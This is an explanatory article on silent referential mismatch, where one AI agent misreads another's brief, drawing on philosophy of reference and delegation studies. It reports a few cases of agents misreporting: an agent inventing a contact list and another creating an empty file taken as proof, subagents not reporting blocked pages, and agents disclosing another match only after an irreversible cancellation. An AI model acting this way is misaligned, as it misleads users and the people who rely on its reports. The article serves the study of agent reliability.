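# Silent referential mismatch in handoffs between AI agents

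## How agents hand over work and how words pick out things

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, a system that produces text, works through a task by using tools, such as those for searching files, running code and sending email. Agents now often pass parts of a job to other agents in ordinary language, usually in a short written message. A silent referential mismatch occurs when the agent that wrote the message uses a word to refer to one thing, the agent that acts on it takes the word to refer to another, and the work goes ahead with no sign of trouble. This section explains how agents delegate and how a phrase like "the report" picks out one report among many.

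### Agents, orchestrators and subagents

*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard agent loop as a cycle of thought, action and observation: the model reasons about the current state, calls a tool, and reads the result before reasoning again. Each cycle adds text to the context window, which holds the text the model can take into account at one time and serves as the agent's working memory. As the window fills up, software can compress the older history into a summary, but if the summary omits an early instruction, the agent continues without it and without any warning that it is missing.

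Delegation is another way to save room in an agent's context window. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Subagents* that these windows usually hold at most about a million tokens (word fragments), and that models often do better on benchmarks below 200,000. He describes a subagent as a fresh copy of the agent with a new window and a new prompt. The orchestrator is the agent that divides up the job and collects the results. In its guide *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recommends this arrangement as the starting point for most uses, but warns that critical details often disappear after several handoffs through the orchestrator. In other arrangements, long-lived agents can take tasks from a shared queue, or read and write a common store, and a receiver may have more history to draw on.

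A handoff is the point at which one agent passes a task, result or instruction to another that does not share its full context. The agent that writes the message is the sender, and the agent that acts on it is the receiver. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a typical example. Its subagents start with their own standing instructions and a task message from the main agent. In most cases, they also receive the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code. According to Anthropic, a subagent does not see the user's conversation or the files that the main agent has already read. The main agent passes on only the text of its prompt, so Anthropic tells developers to include any file paths, error messages or decisions that the subagent needs. The subagent returns only its final message. A fork is an exception because it starts with the entire conversation.

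The subagent also has few ways to ask questions. In Claude Code, forks are the only subagents that get the tool for asking the user a question. Many subagents do have a messaging tool that can reach other named agents in the session, so a subagent may be able to ask the sender, but it has to decide to do so.

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, call this gap between the two contexts an information boundary, and they measured some of its effect on accuracy. They asked four models released in 2025 to look up facts such as the publication years of books. Either a single agent searched the web itself, or an orchestrator had to delegate each question to a subagent that started with a fresh context and returned only its final answer. The orchestrator and subagent ran on the same underlying model, so they differed only in what each had in its context window. On facts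 too recent for the models to have learned in training, the single agent averaged 75% accuracy and forced delegation averaged 66%. Part of the difference arose because subagents ran into web pages they could not open and did not always report it. Wording was also a recurrent cause. One orchestrator needed the release year of *The Calamity Club*, a book, but asked its subagent for "the most notable film or short film" of that title. This mistake began with the sender, unlike a mismatch in which two agents interpret a word differently, but it shows how completely the receiver depends on the phrasing it gets.

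### One brief, from sender to receiver

Suppose a manager spends an afternoon preparing a product launch with an orchestrating agent. They go through several files, move the launch date from 3 March to 10 March, and agree that Alex Moreno in legal must approve the customer announcement. The manager asks the agent to get that done. The orchestrator starts a subagent and writes it a brief: "Update the launch document and send it to Alex."

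The sentence is clear to anyone who followed the afternoon's conversation. The subagent has access to the shared folder and the address book, but it has to work out more of what the sentence refers to.

| Words in the brief | What they stand for in the sender's history | What the receiver has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| "Update" | Change the launch date to 10 March | No mention of what has changed |
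| "the launch document" | The customer announcement, second draft | An announcement in two drafts and an internal launch plan |
| "send" | Email, with a request for approval | An email tool and a chat tool |
| "it" | The revised announcement, as a file | A file, a link, or a note of the changes |
| "Alex" | Alex Moreno, legal | Alex Moreno, and Alex Chen at a partner company |

A competent subagent can complete this job in several ways, some of which send an internal launch plan to someone outside the company. No tool returns an error when this happens, because the file exists and the address works.

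### How a phrase picks out one thing

A word's referent is the particular thing, record, value or category that it stands for in a message. A candidate is anything that fits the words and could be the referent. In his influential 1950 article "On Referring", the philosopher P. F. Strawson described the "uniquely referring use" of expressions, by which people mention an individual person, object, event or place. His examples include pronouns, proper names and singular phrases that begin with "the", and the brief to the subagent contains one of each.

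A speaker who uses a definite description, such as "the launch document", takes for granted that exactly one thing fits it. Bertrand Russell and Strawson disagreed about how this works. On Russell's theory, anyone who says that the king of France is bald states, among other things, that France has a king. On Strawson's, as S. Marc Cohen (2008) explains in his lecture notes, the speaker presupposes that the king exists, treating this as already agreed, and asserts only that he is bald. If France has no king, the remark is then neither true nor false. That conclusion is open to doubt, and a summary on PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, notes that it seems much less plausible for "The King of France is sitting in that chair". For handoffs, Strawson's observation about presupposition matters more than the dispute. An instruction to update "the launch document" doesn't assert that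 there is only one, so the receiving agent has no explicit statement that it might think to check.

There are many launch documents in the world. Andrei Moldovan discusses the standard example, usually credited to Strawson, in which someone walks into an office, sees a pile of books and says "The table is covered with books". The remark seems true even though other tables exist, because something in the situation limits the candidates to one.

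The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, proposed that "the F" refers to the most salient F, the one most prominent at that moment in the conversation. In his example, a cat named Bruce is dashing about the room, so "the cat" means Bruce. Lewis then talks for a while about Albert, a cat who lives in New Zealand, and after a few sentences "the cat" means Albert, though Bruce is still in the room. When Lewis then says that the cat is going to pounce on you, "the cat" means Bruce again, because Albert could not pounce on you from New Zealand.

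Lewis was writing about people, so applying his account to agents is an inference, but it fits the brief closely. After an afternoon of discussion, the customer announcement is the most salient document for the orchestrator. The subagent saw none of that discussion. The most salient document in its new context window may be the first file a search returns, in which case the same three words refer to that file instead.

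Lewis also described how hearers mostly accept a presupposition that nobody has yet agreed to. If someone says that all Fred's children are asleep, a listener who had never heard of any children assumes from then on that Fred has some. Lewis called this accommodation. The missing presupposition comes into existence as soon as the remark requires it, within limits, and "provided that nobody objects", for example by saying "But France has three kings!" He contrasts conversation with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls does not make the count four. Accommodation changes only what the parties take for granted, so when a receiver accepts the phrase "the launch document", the folder still holds several launch documents.

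Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, apply Lewis's rule to agents and argue that a tool result can serve as an objection. In their running example, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and the search displays one reservation but reports two matches. The count contradicts the user's assumption that there is only one. The paper also credits the philosopher Robert Stalnaker with the point that a hearer cannot accommodate when it is unclear which of several candidates the speaker means. Its experiments concern a person instructing an agent, but the same reasoning should apply to a brief from another agent, where tool results may be the only source of an objection before the receiver acts.

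When a name fits two things, software designers face the same choice between rejecting the name and picking one of the two, and Claude Code does each in a different case. If a newer agent has taken over a name that the sender used earlier, the messaging tool does not deliver the message and reports which agent now has the name. If two definition files in the same folder give their agents the same name, Claude Code loads one of them, and which one depends on the file system's reading order.

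### Ambiguity, underspecification and vagueness

The brief can leave the receiver in doubt in different ways, and the differences affect what would help.

"Alex" is ambiguous because more than one candidate remains after the receiver has used the context available to it. If the receiving subagent's instructions mentioned that legal approves all announcements, it could tell from the address book which Alex was meant. The name would then no longer be ambiguous for this receiver, even though two people still share it.

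"Update" is an example of underspecification, which means that information needed for the task is missing, whether or not any word is ambiguous. The subagent may understand the verb and have found the right file but still not know that the date has moved. It cannot work out the new date, 10 March, by choosing between candidates.

The brief has no clear case of vagueness, but suppose it had also told the subagent to notify the large customers. Some customers are plainly large and others plainly small, but the meaning of "large" doesn't settle the cases in between. Lewis makes this point with the word "bald". There are several reasonable ways to draw the line, and nothing in ordinary usage makes one of them right. He adds that the standard shifts with the conversation, so "France is hexagonal" is acceptable in a casual setting but not in a strict one. Two agents can therefore both use "large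 customers" sensibly and end up with different lists, unless someone chooses a cut-off and writes it down.

### How people check, and what a written brief removes

The same gaps are common in human conversation, and people mostly cope with them by grounding. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, define this as the process by which speaker and listener reach a shared belief that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. On their account, a contribution to a conversation takes two steps, in which the speaker says something and the listener then gives evidence of having understood it. In one recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She repeats his last few words as a question and answers no only after he confirms them. Clark and Brennan argue that until he confirmed them, he had uttered a question but had not yet succeeded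 in asking her anything.

They also hold that people look for signs that they have been understood, beyond an absence of objections. Listeners give these signs when they nod or say "uh huh", keep looking at the speaker, and reply in a way that fits. When it matters which object someone means, the checks become more specific. Listeners offer a second description of the same person ("Joe Wright you mean?") or point at the thing. Speakers name an object and wait for an "okay" before saying what to do with it. A speaker who is unsure of a name says it with a questioning tone. One said "a man called Annegra?" and the listener supplied "Allegra". Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back more than 70% of the time.

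It is therefore sensible to use short, imperfect phrases. People try to limit the total work both sides do, and it often takes less work to say something rough and let the listener help fix it than to compose a flawless description alone.

The effort that grounding takes depends on the medium. Of the eight features that Clark and Brennan use to compare media, letters and email have two, since the recipient can reread the message and the writer can revise it before sending. Susan Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, adds that people who write to each other tend to ground larger chunks at a time than people who talk. A brief to a subagent resembles a letter in these respects, though again the comparison extends research on people to agents. The sender cannot pause after "the launch document" to check that the receiver has the right file, or hear a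 doubtful "Alex Moreno?" halfway through the sentence. The sender also cannot point at things, but a file path or an address in the brief serves much the same purpose.

The sender can still revise a message before sending it, and practical advice for users of agents relies on this. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, recommends including in every delegation the outcome, the context, the boundaries and the evidence that would show the work is done. This helps with the gaps that a sender notices. The orchestrator in the invented example had no reason to notice any, because its own context window contained only one Alex and one document under discussion.

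Handoffs between agents also get a fitting reply, but it comes late. When Groucho Marx says "I want you to meet Mr. Jones" and Chico asks where he should meet him, the reply reveals the misunderstanding before anyone acts on it. A subagent normally replies only after finishing the job. Its report may well read "I updated the launch document and sent it to Alex", which repeats the sender's wording and is true whichever document and whichever Alex the subagent chose.

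A receiver that finds two people listed as "Alex" can respond in four ways. It can request clarification from the sender or a person, and it needs an answer before it can choose correctly. It can refuse to act and hand the task back with the reason. It can act on a stated assumption, picking one Alex and saying which, so that others can correct it. Or it can guess, picking one without mentioning the other.

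## What counts as a silent referential mismatch

An agent that finds two people named Alex can at least see that it has a choice to make. Often, though, the receiver sees one clear instruction and carries it out correctly, and the result is still wrong because the sender meant something else. Four conditions separate this failure from ordinary mistakes and omissions:

1. The sender and the receiver use the same term.
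2. The term has a different referent for each of them.
3. Each agent uses the term consistently, judged by its own context.
4. Nothing that passes between the two agents signals the difference before the receiver takes an action that depends on the term.

An observer can tell what a term refers to for an agent from what the agent does with it, such as which file it opens or which address it writes to, or from its answer when asked. The definition therefore doesn't depend on whether language models understand words. Similarly, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses words like "planning" to describe patterns of behaviour without implying human-like understanding.

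The hypothetical brief "Update the launch document and send it to Alex" can meet all four conditions. Suppose the orchestrator means the customer announcement, but the subagent takes "the launch document" to be the internal launch plan. Neither agent changes its interpretation, and the subagent edits the plan and emails it before either agent has mentioned a file name.

### What happens when a condition is missing

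A referential mismatch requires a shared term that the receiver can misread. Reid and colleagues give an example without one, in which a company chatbot passes a travel request to a booking agent. A contractor wants to fly to Sydney for a conference, but the chatbot's message omits the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. This is underspecification, because the booking agent supplied missing details, and reading the message more carefully would not have told it where the contractor lived.

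Two agents can have the same referent and still disagree about the facts. Stojanovska and colleagues recorded an orchestrator that received the correct publication year of the novel *A Gathering of Shadows*, 2016, and rejected it because it believed the answer was 2022. Both agents meant the same book. Agents can also agree with each other but not with the person who set the task. Reid and colleagues describe how agents that work together may gradually adapt their reading of a task until it no longer fits that person's intention. Comparing the agents with each other would not reveal this.

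An agent may also contradict itself. Suppose Alex Moreno is the required approver for the announcement throughout the orchestrator's history, but the orchestrator names Alex Chen in its brief. Someone could find this mistake by reading the orchestrator's log alone, whereas finding a referential mismatch requires comparing the two agents' logs.

The last condition is silence, which means that no message between the agents reveals the mismatch before the subagent acts. If the subagent asks "I have the internal launch plan open, is that the one?" before it edits anything, the agents still started with different referents, but the difference only adds one message. A search result that lists two launch documents gives the subagent a reason to speak up, but the orchestrator doesn't see that result, so the mismatch remains silent until the subagent says something. A report that arrives after the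 email has gone out is too late, because the subagent has already used the right tool on the wrong target.

### A novel, a song and a clear brief

The delegation experiments by Stojanovska and colleagues include a well-documented case. They used four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking) and four datasets, which covered the publication years of books, the ages at which people won Nobel Prizes, countries' GDP growth rates, and the launch years of award-winning products. Each dataset had older facts, from 2014 to 2021, and recent ones, from 2025 and 2026. The older facts predate every model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end, and the recent ones became available after it.

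The researchers tested two configurations besides the single agent and forced delegation. In one, the model had no tools and answered from memory. In the other, called optional delegation, the orchestrator could not search the web itself and chose whether to answer each item from memory or pass it to a subagent. The table gives average accuracy across models and datasets.

| Configuration | Older facts | Recent facts |
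|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

On average, forced delegation matched the single agent on older facts, so the nine-point gap appeared only on recent ones. But of the 32 combinations of model, dataset and period, forced delegation did worse in 21, better in 10 and equally well in one.

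One of the recent books was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5's training data end in September 2024, so they don't include the novel, but Lord Huron had released a song with the same name years earlier. As orchestrator, GPT-5 asked its subagent when the song was released. The subagent correctly answered 2015 for the song, and the user got the wrong year for the book.

The mismatch here is between the user and the orchestrator, GPT-5. The user meant a novel by the title, but GPT-5 took it to mean a song and did not mention this assumption to the user before delegating. There was no mismatch between the orchestrator and the subagent, because both meant the song. The brief was unusually precise, naming both the type of work and the artist, so a subagent that checked it for ambiguity would have found none.

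The user's prompt seems to have left the type of work open. It asked for the "release year" of each title in a list, and the researchers treated a word like "novel" as the orchestrator's addition. The other titles were also books, which might have made the type clear, but a subagent given one title at a time could not see them.

A person made the original request, so this is not strictly a mismatch between two agents. The same thing could presumably happen later in a chain of agents, if one misreads a title in a message and then gives the next a precise brief about the wrong work.

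In the search for *The Calamity Club*, the book that an orchestrator took for a film, the subagent's search results pointed to the 2026 book three times. The subagent still guessed 1913, and the orchestrator adopted that as its answer. A single agent is less exposed to this problem because its own assumption, the search results and the user's question are all in the same context window.

Stojanovska and colleagues also mention that subagents can return a wrong answer when several books share a title. If the orchestrator meant a particular book, this would be a mismatch between the two agents, but the researchers do not count such cases.

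### How much of the loss came from wrong referents

To see how often orchestrators changed the question, the researchers had another language model compare the first brief about each book with the user's wording and pick out added details, such as the author or the medium (book, film or song). GPT-5 added the most. Under forced delegation, it named the medium in up to 98% of its briefs about older books, and 93% of those labels were correct. For recent books, only 6% of the labels were correct under forced delegation and 4% under optional delegation. GPT-5 named authors much less often for recent books, and every author it named in those briefs was wrong.

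Adding a detail is not a fault in itself. One orchestrator named Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*, which helped the subagent find the right book. Telling orchestrators never to add details would prevent some wrong referents, but it would also remove information that helps subagents identify the right ones.

These percentages do not show how many wrong answers came from wrong labels. GPT-5 answered 60% of the recent book questions correctly under forced delegation, even though 94% of the medium labels it added were wrong. Either it labelled fewer than half of those books, or some of the wrong labels did not lead to wrong answers, perhaps because a later brief corrected them.

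The results for each dataset show roughly where the loss arose. On recent books, average accuracy across the four models fell from 0.84 for the single agent to 0.67 under forced delegation. Each dataset makes up a quarter of the overall average, so books account for about four of the nine points lost. GDP questions account for about three, all due to GPT-5, whose accuracy dropped from 0.89 to 0.35. These questions name a country and a year, so an agent is unlikely to mistake what they refer to.

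Blocked web pages are a more likely explanation for the GDP result. When the researchers told subagents to report pages they could not open, GPT-5's accuracy under forced delegation rose from 0.35 to 0.44. However, the same instruction lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 0.73 to 0.64, so it is hard to say how much even blocked pages contributed.

Wrong referents may explain much of the loss on books but probably explain little of the loss on GDP growth. The researchers did not trace each wrong answer to its cause, so the study doesn't support a more precise estimate.

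### AgentAsk's four handoff errors

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied handoffs more generally and sorted the errors they found into four types. They then trained a small model, AgentAsk, to check the messages between agents and send a short question when something looks wrong.

A data gap is a missing detail that the next agent needs. In the paper's example, a programming task asks for the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. The first agent's plan assumes that the string isn't empty, so code that follows the plan would crash on an empty string. A constraint that an agent omits when summarising its history would also be a data gap.

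Signal corruption occurs when a wrong value, unit or structure enters the chain and later agents reuse it as fact. In one example, a student reads a third of a 120-page book on Monday and a quarter of the remainder on Tuesday. An agent mistakenly takes a quarter of the whole book for Tuesday and passes on a count of 50 unread pages instead of 60.

Referential drift means that names or symbols stop referring to the same thing from one message to the next. Lin and colleagues illustrate it with a word problem about an Easter egg hunt. Tank collects 20 fewer eggs in the second round than in the first, but the first agent writes an equation in which Tank's second total is 20 less than *Emma's* first. An agent using that equation concludes that the six other egg hunters collected 200 eggs, but the correct answer is 220.

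A capability gap arises when a task goes to an agent that lacks the right skills. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a tree is 100 metres tall at the end of 2017 and grows by 10% a year. An agent in the role of an economist is asked "How long has the tree grown" by the end of 2019 and answers "2 years". Lin and colleagues take the question to be about height, so AgentAsk redirects it to an agent that can calculate the growth of 21 metres.

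Only the egg hunt example is labeled referential drift, but the reading and tree examples also depend on what a phrase refers to. "One quarter" can mean a quarter of the book or a quarter of what remains, and "how long" can ask for a time or a length. The egg hunt is a doubtful case of mismatch between two agents because, as in the song example, the mismatch came before the handoff. The first agent misread the problem and wrote its misreading down as an explicit equation, which the next agent would presumably read the same way.

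Lin and colleagues' instructions for AgentAsk come closer to the definition above. In them, drift occurs when agents "bind to different entities", and the warning signs include pronouns, reused symbols, unlabelled columns and conflicting aliases.

Annotators went through 824 logs of multi-agent runs, message by message, to find out how common the four types are. Signal corruption made up 36.8% of the errors, data gaps 29.1%, referential drift 27.3% and capability gaps 6.8%. The annotators agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In separate runs on five benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, referential drift made up 20.7% of the errors, and data gaps were the largest group at 36.8%.

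The percentages in each set add up to 100%, so they show how the errors divide among the four types but not how often a handoff goes wrong. A system with one faulty message in a thousand and a system with one in two could both have 27.3% of their errors in the same type.

Different labelling methods may explain part of the difference between the two shares. People labelled the 824 logs, but the benchmark labels probably came from AgentAsk itself, which has to name an error type whenever it asks a question. AgentAsk has no basis for asking about a mismatch that leaves no sign in the message, so the benchmark figure may leave out the most silent cases.

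### Why other counts give different frequencies

Cemri and colleagues (2025) presented an earlier taxonomy, MAST, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Its closest category is "fail to ask for clarification", which applies when an agent proceeds despite an ambiguity. According to Reid and colleagues, Cemri and colleagues attribute such failures to agents not modeling what other agents know or need.

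*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses MAST to classify the failures of its own agents and attributes 6.8% of them to failing to ask. The wider group of problems between agents, which also includes withholding information and drifting off the task, accounts for 32.3%. Reid and colleagues cite a similar finding that miscoordination caused roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems.

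Failing to ask and referential mismatch only partly overlap. A subagent that picks the right Alex without checking has failed to ask, but no mismatch has occurred. Failing to ask can also include filling in missing information. The subagent that looked up the song would not count as failing to ask, because its brief left nothing unclear.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines debates in which several agents answer the same question, then revise their answers after seeing each other's. Of 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer, the researchers labelled 98 as interpretation mismatches, meaning that agents interpreted the task, its terms or the answer it called for differently. They labelled 351 as question misinterpretations. In 55 debates, the group treated two answers as equivalent although they referred to different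 people, values, dates or claims.

| Source | Category | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, audit | Referential drift | 27.3% | Errors of four types in 824 logs |
| Lin and colleagues, benchmarks | Referential drift | 20.7% | Errors of the same four types in benchmark runs |
| *Think Locally, Explain Globally* | Fail to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Failures in the paper's own agent runs |
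| Pitre and colleagues | Interpretation mismatch between agents | 3.1% | Failed debates, with several labels possible for each |
| Pitre and colleagues | Question misinterpretation | 10.9% | Failed debates, with several labels possible for each |
| Pitre and colleagues | False equivalence between distinct answers | 1.7% | Failed debates, with several labels possible for each |

The two studies counted differently, so this table does not show that referential problems are nine times as common in Lin and colleagues' logs as in Pitre and colleagues' debates. Lin and colleagues assigned each error to only one type, so a rise in one type lowers the share of the others. Pitre and colleagues counted debates and could give one debate many labels. In their study, 94.9% of failed debates received a label for failing to correct an error, and this did not reduce the percentage for any other label.

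The settings also give agents different chances to misunderstand each other. Debating agents all start with the full question, whereas a subagent usually has only its brief. Debating agents also read each other's explanations, which may be why Pitre and colleagues found interpretation mismatches easier to repair than most other errors. Pitre and colleagues caution that their debates do not fully represent agents that work together mainly through files, tools or shared memory. The benchmark tasks used by Lin and colleagues also differ from office work. The referents in those tasks are often quantities in a word problem, whose full text settles what each symbol should mean.

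It is unclear how often silent referential mismatches occur in practice, because none of these papers reports a rate that would carry over from one system to another. Such a rate would have to be measured per handoff, and it would require a record of what the term referred to for the sender and for the receiver.

### Hard cases

Suppose the orchestrator means Alex Moreno, and the subagent emails Moreno only because that entry comes first in the address book. There is no mismatch, but the subagent still guessed. With *k* equally likely candidates, such guesses will be wrong (*k* − 1)/*k* of the time, or half the time when there are two. A count of mismatches therefore misses handoffs in which the receiver chose correctly without a good reason.

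A correct final answer can also hide a mismatch. If Lord Huron's song had come out in 2026, the user would have received the right year for the wrong work. This would still be a mismatch, because the definition depends on the referents, not on whether the answer is correct. Studies that examine only failed runs will miss such cases. Pitre and colleagues also checked 500 debates that ended correctly and found at least one error of some kind in 91.2% of them.

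Two names for one thing cause a different problem. A sender may ask for "the Q3 deck" when the receiver's folder lists the same file as "board presentation". If the receiver doesn't realize that both names refer to the same file, it may report the file missing or create a second one. AgentAsk's instructions count conflicting aliases as referential drift, and Lin and colleagues compare them to teammates whose conversation splits in two because they use different names for the same object. Under the definition here, this is not a mismatch, because neither agent attaches the wrong referent to a term. It would be a mismatch if the folder also contained an old file called "Q3 deck" and the receiver opened that one.

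Sometimes the term refers to nothing. Reid and colleagues describe an episode in AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, which the other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list.

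The phrase had no referent, so the agents did not have different referents for it. It falsely presupposed that a referent existed, like "the king of France" in Strawson's example, and the agents accommodated that presupposition. Once the file existed, a mismatch could have followed if one agent had used "the list" to mean the empty file and another had used it to mean the 93 addresses.

The most awkward cases involve categories that differ only at the edges. Suppose a company has 500 customers. The sender counts a customer as large if it spends more than a certain amount, and the receiver goes by the number of employees. The sender's rule picks out 40 customers and the receiver's picks out 43, with 38 on both lists. The lists differ on seven customers, two that only the sender would include and five that only the receiver would.

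It makes more sense to count only differences over things that the task involves, because otherwise almost every category word would produce a mismatch. Let *S* be the set of things to which the sender would apply the term, *R* the receiver's set, and *T* the set of things that the task involves. The referents differ for this task if at least one member of *T* belongs to exactly one of *S* and *R*.

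By this test, a job that involves only customers on both lists contains no mismatch. The same two agents may have a mismatch the next month, when a job involves a customer on only one list, even though neither has changed its rule. Such differences are easy to miss because the agents agree about nearly every customer. Someone who compared the agents' answers for ten random customers would miss the difference about 87% of the time.

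The test assumes that each agent applies its own rule consistently. If the receiver calls a customer large one day but not the next, given the same information, its list has no stable boundary to compare with the sender's. When both agents are consistent, the receiver hasn't misused a vague word like "large", but it may still write to customers the sender never meant to include.

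## Ambiguity the receiving agent can see and ambiguity it cannot

An agent briefed to email Alex will ask which Alex only if it has reason to think there are two. That reason may come from an address book that lists both, a search result that mentions a second match, or the brief itself. If none of these reveals the second Alex, the agent has no more reason to ask than if there were only one.

Zhao and colleagues studied this difference in experiments where a person tells an agent to change or delete a record. They proposed a standard for when the agent may act, proved a limit on what any agent can do when its tools hide a second candidate, and measured how agents behaved as they varied how much a search tool revealed.

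### The look-or-ask standard

The request to cancel Sophia Silva's flight, their running example, rests on the claim that exactly one reservation fits her name. Under the standard, the agent may cancel only if each claim behind the act meets at least one of three conditions:

1. The evidence settles the claim. For example, a search that lists every match returns one reservation.
2. The user resolves the claim. The agent asks about it as an open question, and before the agent acts, the user says which reservation to cancel or explicitly authorizes the act as it stands.
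3. The agent discloses the doubt to the user while the act can still be undone.

The first condition can be defined exactly. Let *σ* be the set of situations that could have produced everything the agent has observed, and let *φ* be the set of situations in which the claim is true. The evidence settles the claim if *σ* ⊆ *φ*, which means the claim is true in every situation the agent has not ruled out. It refutes the claim if *σ* ∩ *φ* = ∅. Otherwise, the claim remains open.

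When the search reports two matches, every situation in *σ* has two matching reservations, so the count refutes the claim. A search that returns only the first match can't settle the claim, because the result looks the same whether there is one matching reservation or two. An agent with only this search tool must therefore ask every time. With a count or a full list, it can act when there is one match and ask when there are two.

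### Objections to the standard

The first condition doesn't depend on how likely a second candidate is, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose instead that an agent should ask only if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of the question on the user. Suppose one customer in a thousand shares a name with another, the search returns the right one in half of those cases, and a wrong cancellation costs $200. Cancelling without asking then loses an average of 10 cents per request, which few users would want to answer a question to save.

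This is a good argument against asking the user every time, but a weaker one against checking for other matches. A search that lists every match takes none of the user's time, and the agent no longer has to estimate how likely it is that a name is shared. It also has little basis for that estimate if its search tool never shows more than one record. The developer who controls the database could count the shared names, but could also make the search report them.

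Another objection is that an agent can breach the standard because of a risk it had no way to notice. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, is more lenient. In *Gardenhire v. Phoenix Title and Trust Co* (1970), a company handled the payments for a land sale. A seller had told it to pass his share of each $200 monthly payment to his former wife as child support. The buyers then paid off the balance early, and the company sent her $9,749.31. The Arizona Court of Appeals ruled that the company should have contacted the seller first, because the documents it held already made his intention unclear. But under the rule the court applied, an agent who acts in good faith is protected if the ambiguity comes from facts of which he has no notice.

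Zhao and colleagues cite the same rule. They also accept that when a tool hides records without notice, an agent's decision to act "tests the interface more than the agent". The standard is therefore better for judging an agent and its tools together than for testing whether the agent was careless.

The second condition depends on the user knowing and giving a detail that tells the candidates apart. In one version of the retail test described below, agents could see two customers with the same name, and 67 times they questioned which account was right but then changed the wrong one. In 64 of these cases, the simulated user had given an answer that seemed to settle the matter, either by confirming the agent's choice (36 times) or by giving a detail of the wrong account (28 times). The simulated user had no email address to give, and it often picked one that the agent had listed. Zhao and colleagues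 do not count these changes as licensed.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for the third condition. It tested an agent that estimates the value of asking and of acting, then chooses the higher. On ambiguous questions where the user could easily correct a wrong answer, the agent often estimated that asking first had no advantage. However, a wrong answer to a question is easier to take back than an email to the wrong person, and the user can correct only the mistakes they know about.

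Zhao and colleagues' reversible-act test suggests that agents often act without telling users that there was another match. They gave 13 agents an action tool whose description said that the act could be undone at any time, and a tool for undoing it. When the search reported a second match without showing it, 12 of the 13 acted in at least some runs. Eleven of those 12 told the user about the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted. Some agents that had held back from a permanent act were also more willing to take a reversible one. In one variant, four agents acted more often by 21 to 44 percentage points.

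Disclosure can also come too late. When the cancellation was permanent, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other reservation in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only after it had cancelled.

It is also hard to decide which claims an action depends on. An agent that acts on the brief "Update the launch document and send it to Alex" assumes that there is one such document and one Alex, that the draft is current, and that Alex is allowed to see it. The standard applies to every such claim but gives the agent no way to list them. Zhao and colleagues test only two kinds of claim, that one record fits a description and that a record is empty. They do not test claims about ownership or authority.

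### A limit on every agent

Suppose a subagent's search tool returns only the first matching file. In one case, the shared folder holds a single launch document, the customer announcement. In a second case, the folder also holds the internal launch plan, but the search still returns the announcement. Nothing else the subagent is allowed to read differs between the two cases.

If the subagent would edit the announcement without asking in 95% of runs in the first world, it will do the same in 95% of runs in the second. If it always asks, to be safe in the second world, it will also ask in the first, where the question is unnecessary. A more capable model would have the same problem, because it would have no more information to reason from.

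Zhao and colleagues prove this by going through the agent's moves one at a time. An agent chooses each move based on what it has seen so far. At the start, it has seen the same instruction in both worlds, so each possible first move has the same probability in both. If that move is a lookup, the possible results and their probabilities are also the same in both worlds, so the same holds for the next move. This continues until the agent asks a question or acts. The probability that it acts before asking is therefore the same in both worlds.

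The proof also covers worlds that are only nearly alike. Let *α*₁ and *α*₂ be the probabilities that the agent acts before asking in the two worlds, and let *ε* be the largest difference between the worlds in the probability of any set of transcripts up to that point. Then |*α*₁ − *α*₂| ≤ *ε*. For example, if a search tool reveals the second file in only 5% of runs, and the runs are otherwise alike, *α*₁ and *α*₂ can differ by at most five percentage points.

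A second result is that if the world with a hidden candidate looks the same as the world without one, adding a check to the agent reduces acting equally in both worlds before the agent asks its first question. The check could be an extra line in the agent's prompt, a model that reviews its actions, or a gate that can block a tool call. It can make the agent more cautious in general, but not specifically when a hidden candidate exists.

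*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested gates of this kind on requests such as "email Alex about the launch". Agents built on five models always chose the right tool across 60 test tasks, but without a gate they acted on the wrong person, document or other item in 24% to 26% of runs. Gates that blocked the action until the agent had identified its target eliminated these errors, although the agents then completed fewer tasks directly. Such a gate works from the candidates that a search retrieves, so it presumably could not catch cases where the search left one out.

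The agent can get around the limit by asking a question, since the proof covers only what happens before the first question. Someone can also give it a lookup that returns different results in the two worlds.

### Hidden, counted and listed candidates

To find out how much the lookup matters, Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 task templates across 14 domains. Each template gave an agent an instruction that named a record, along with one tool each for searching, opening records, and taking an irreversible action. The system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, stated only the agent's role, such as travel assistant.

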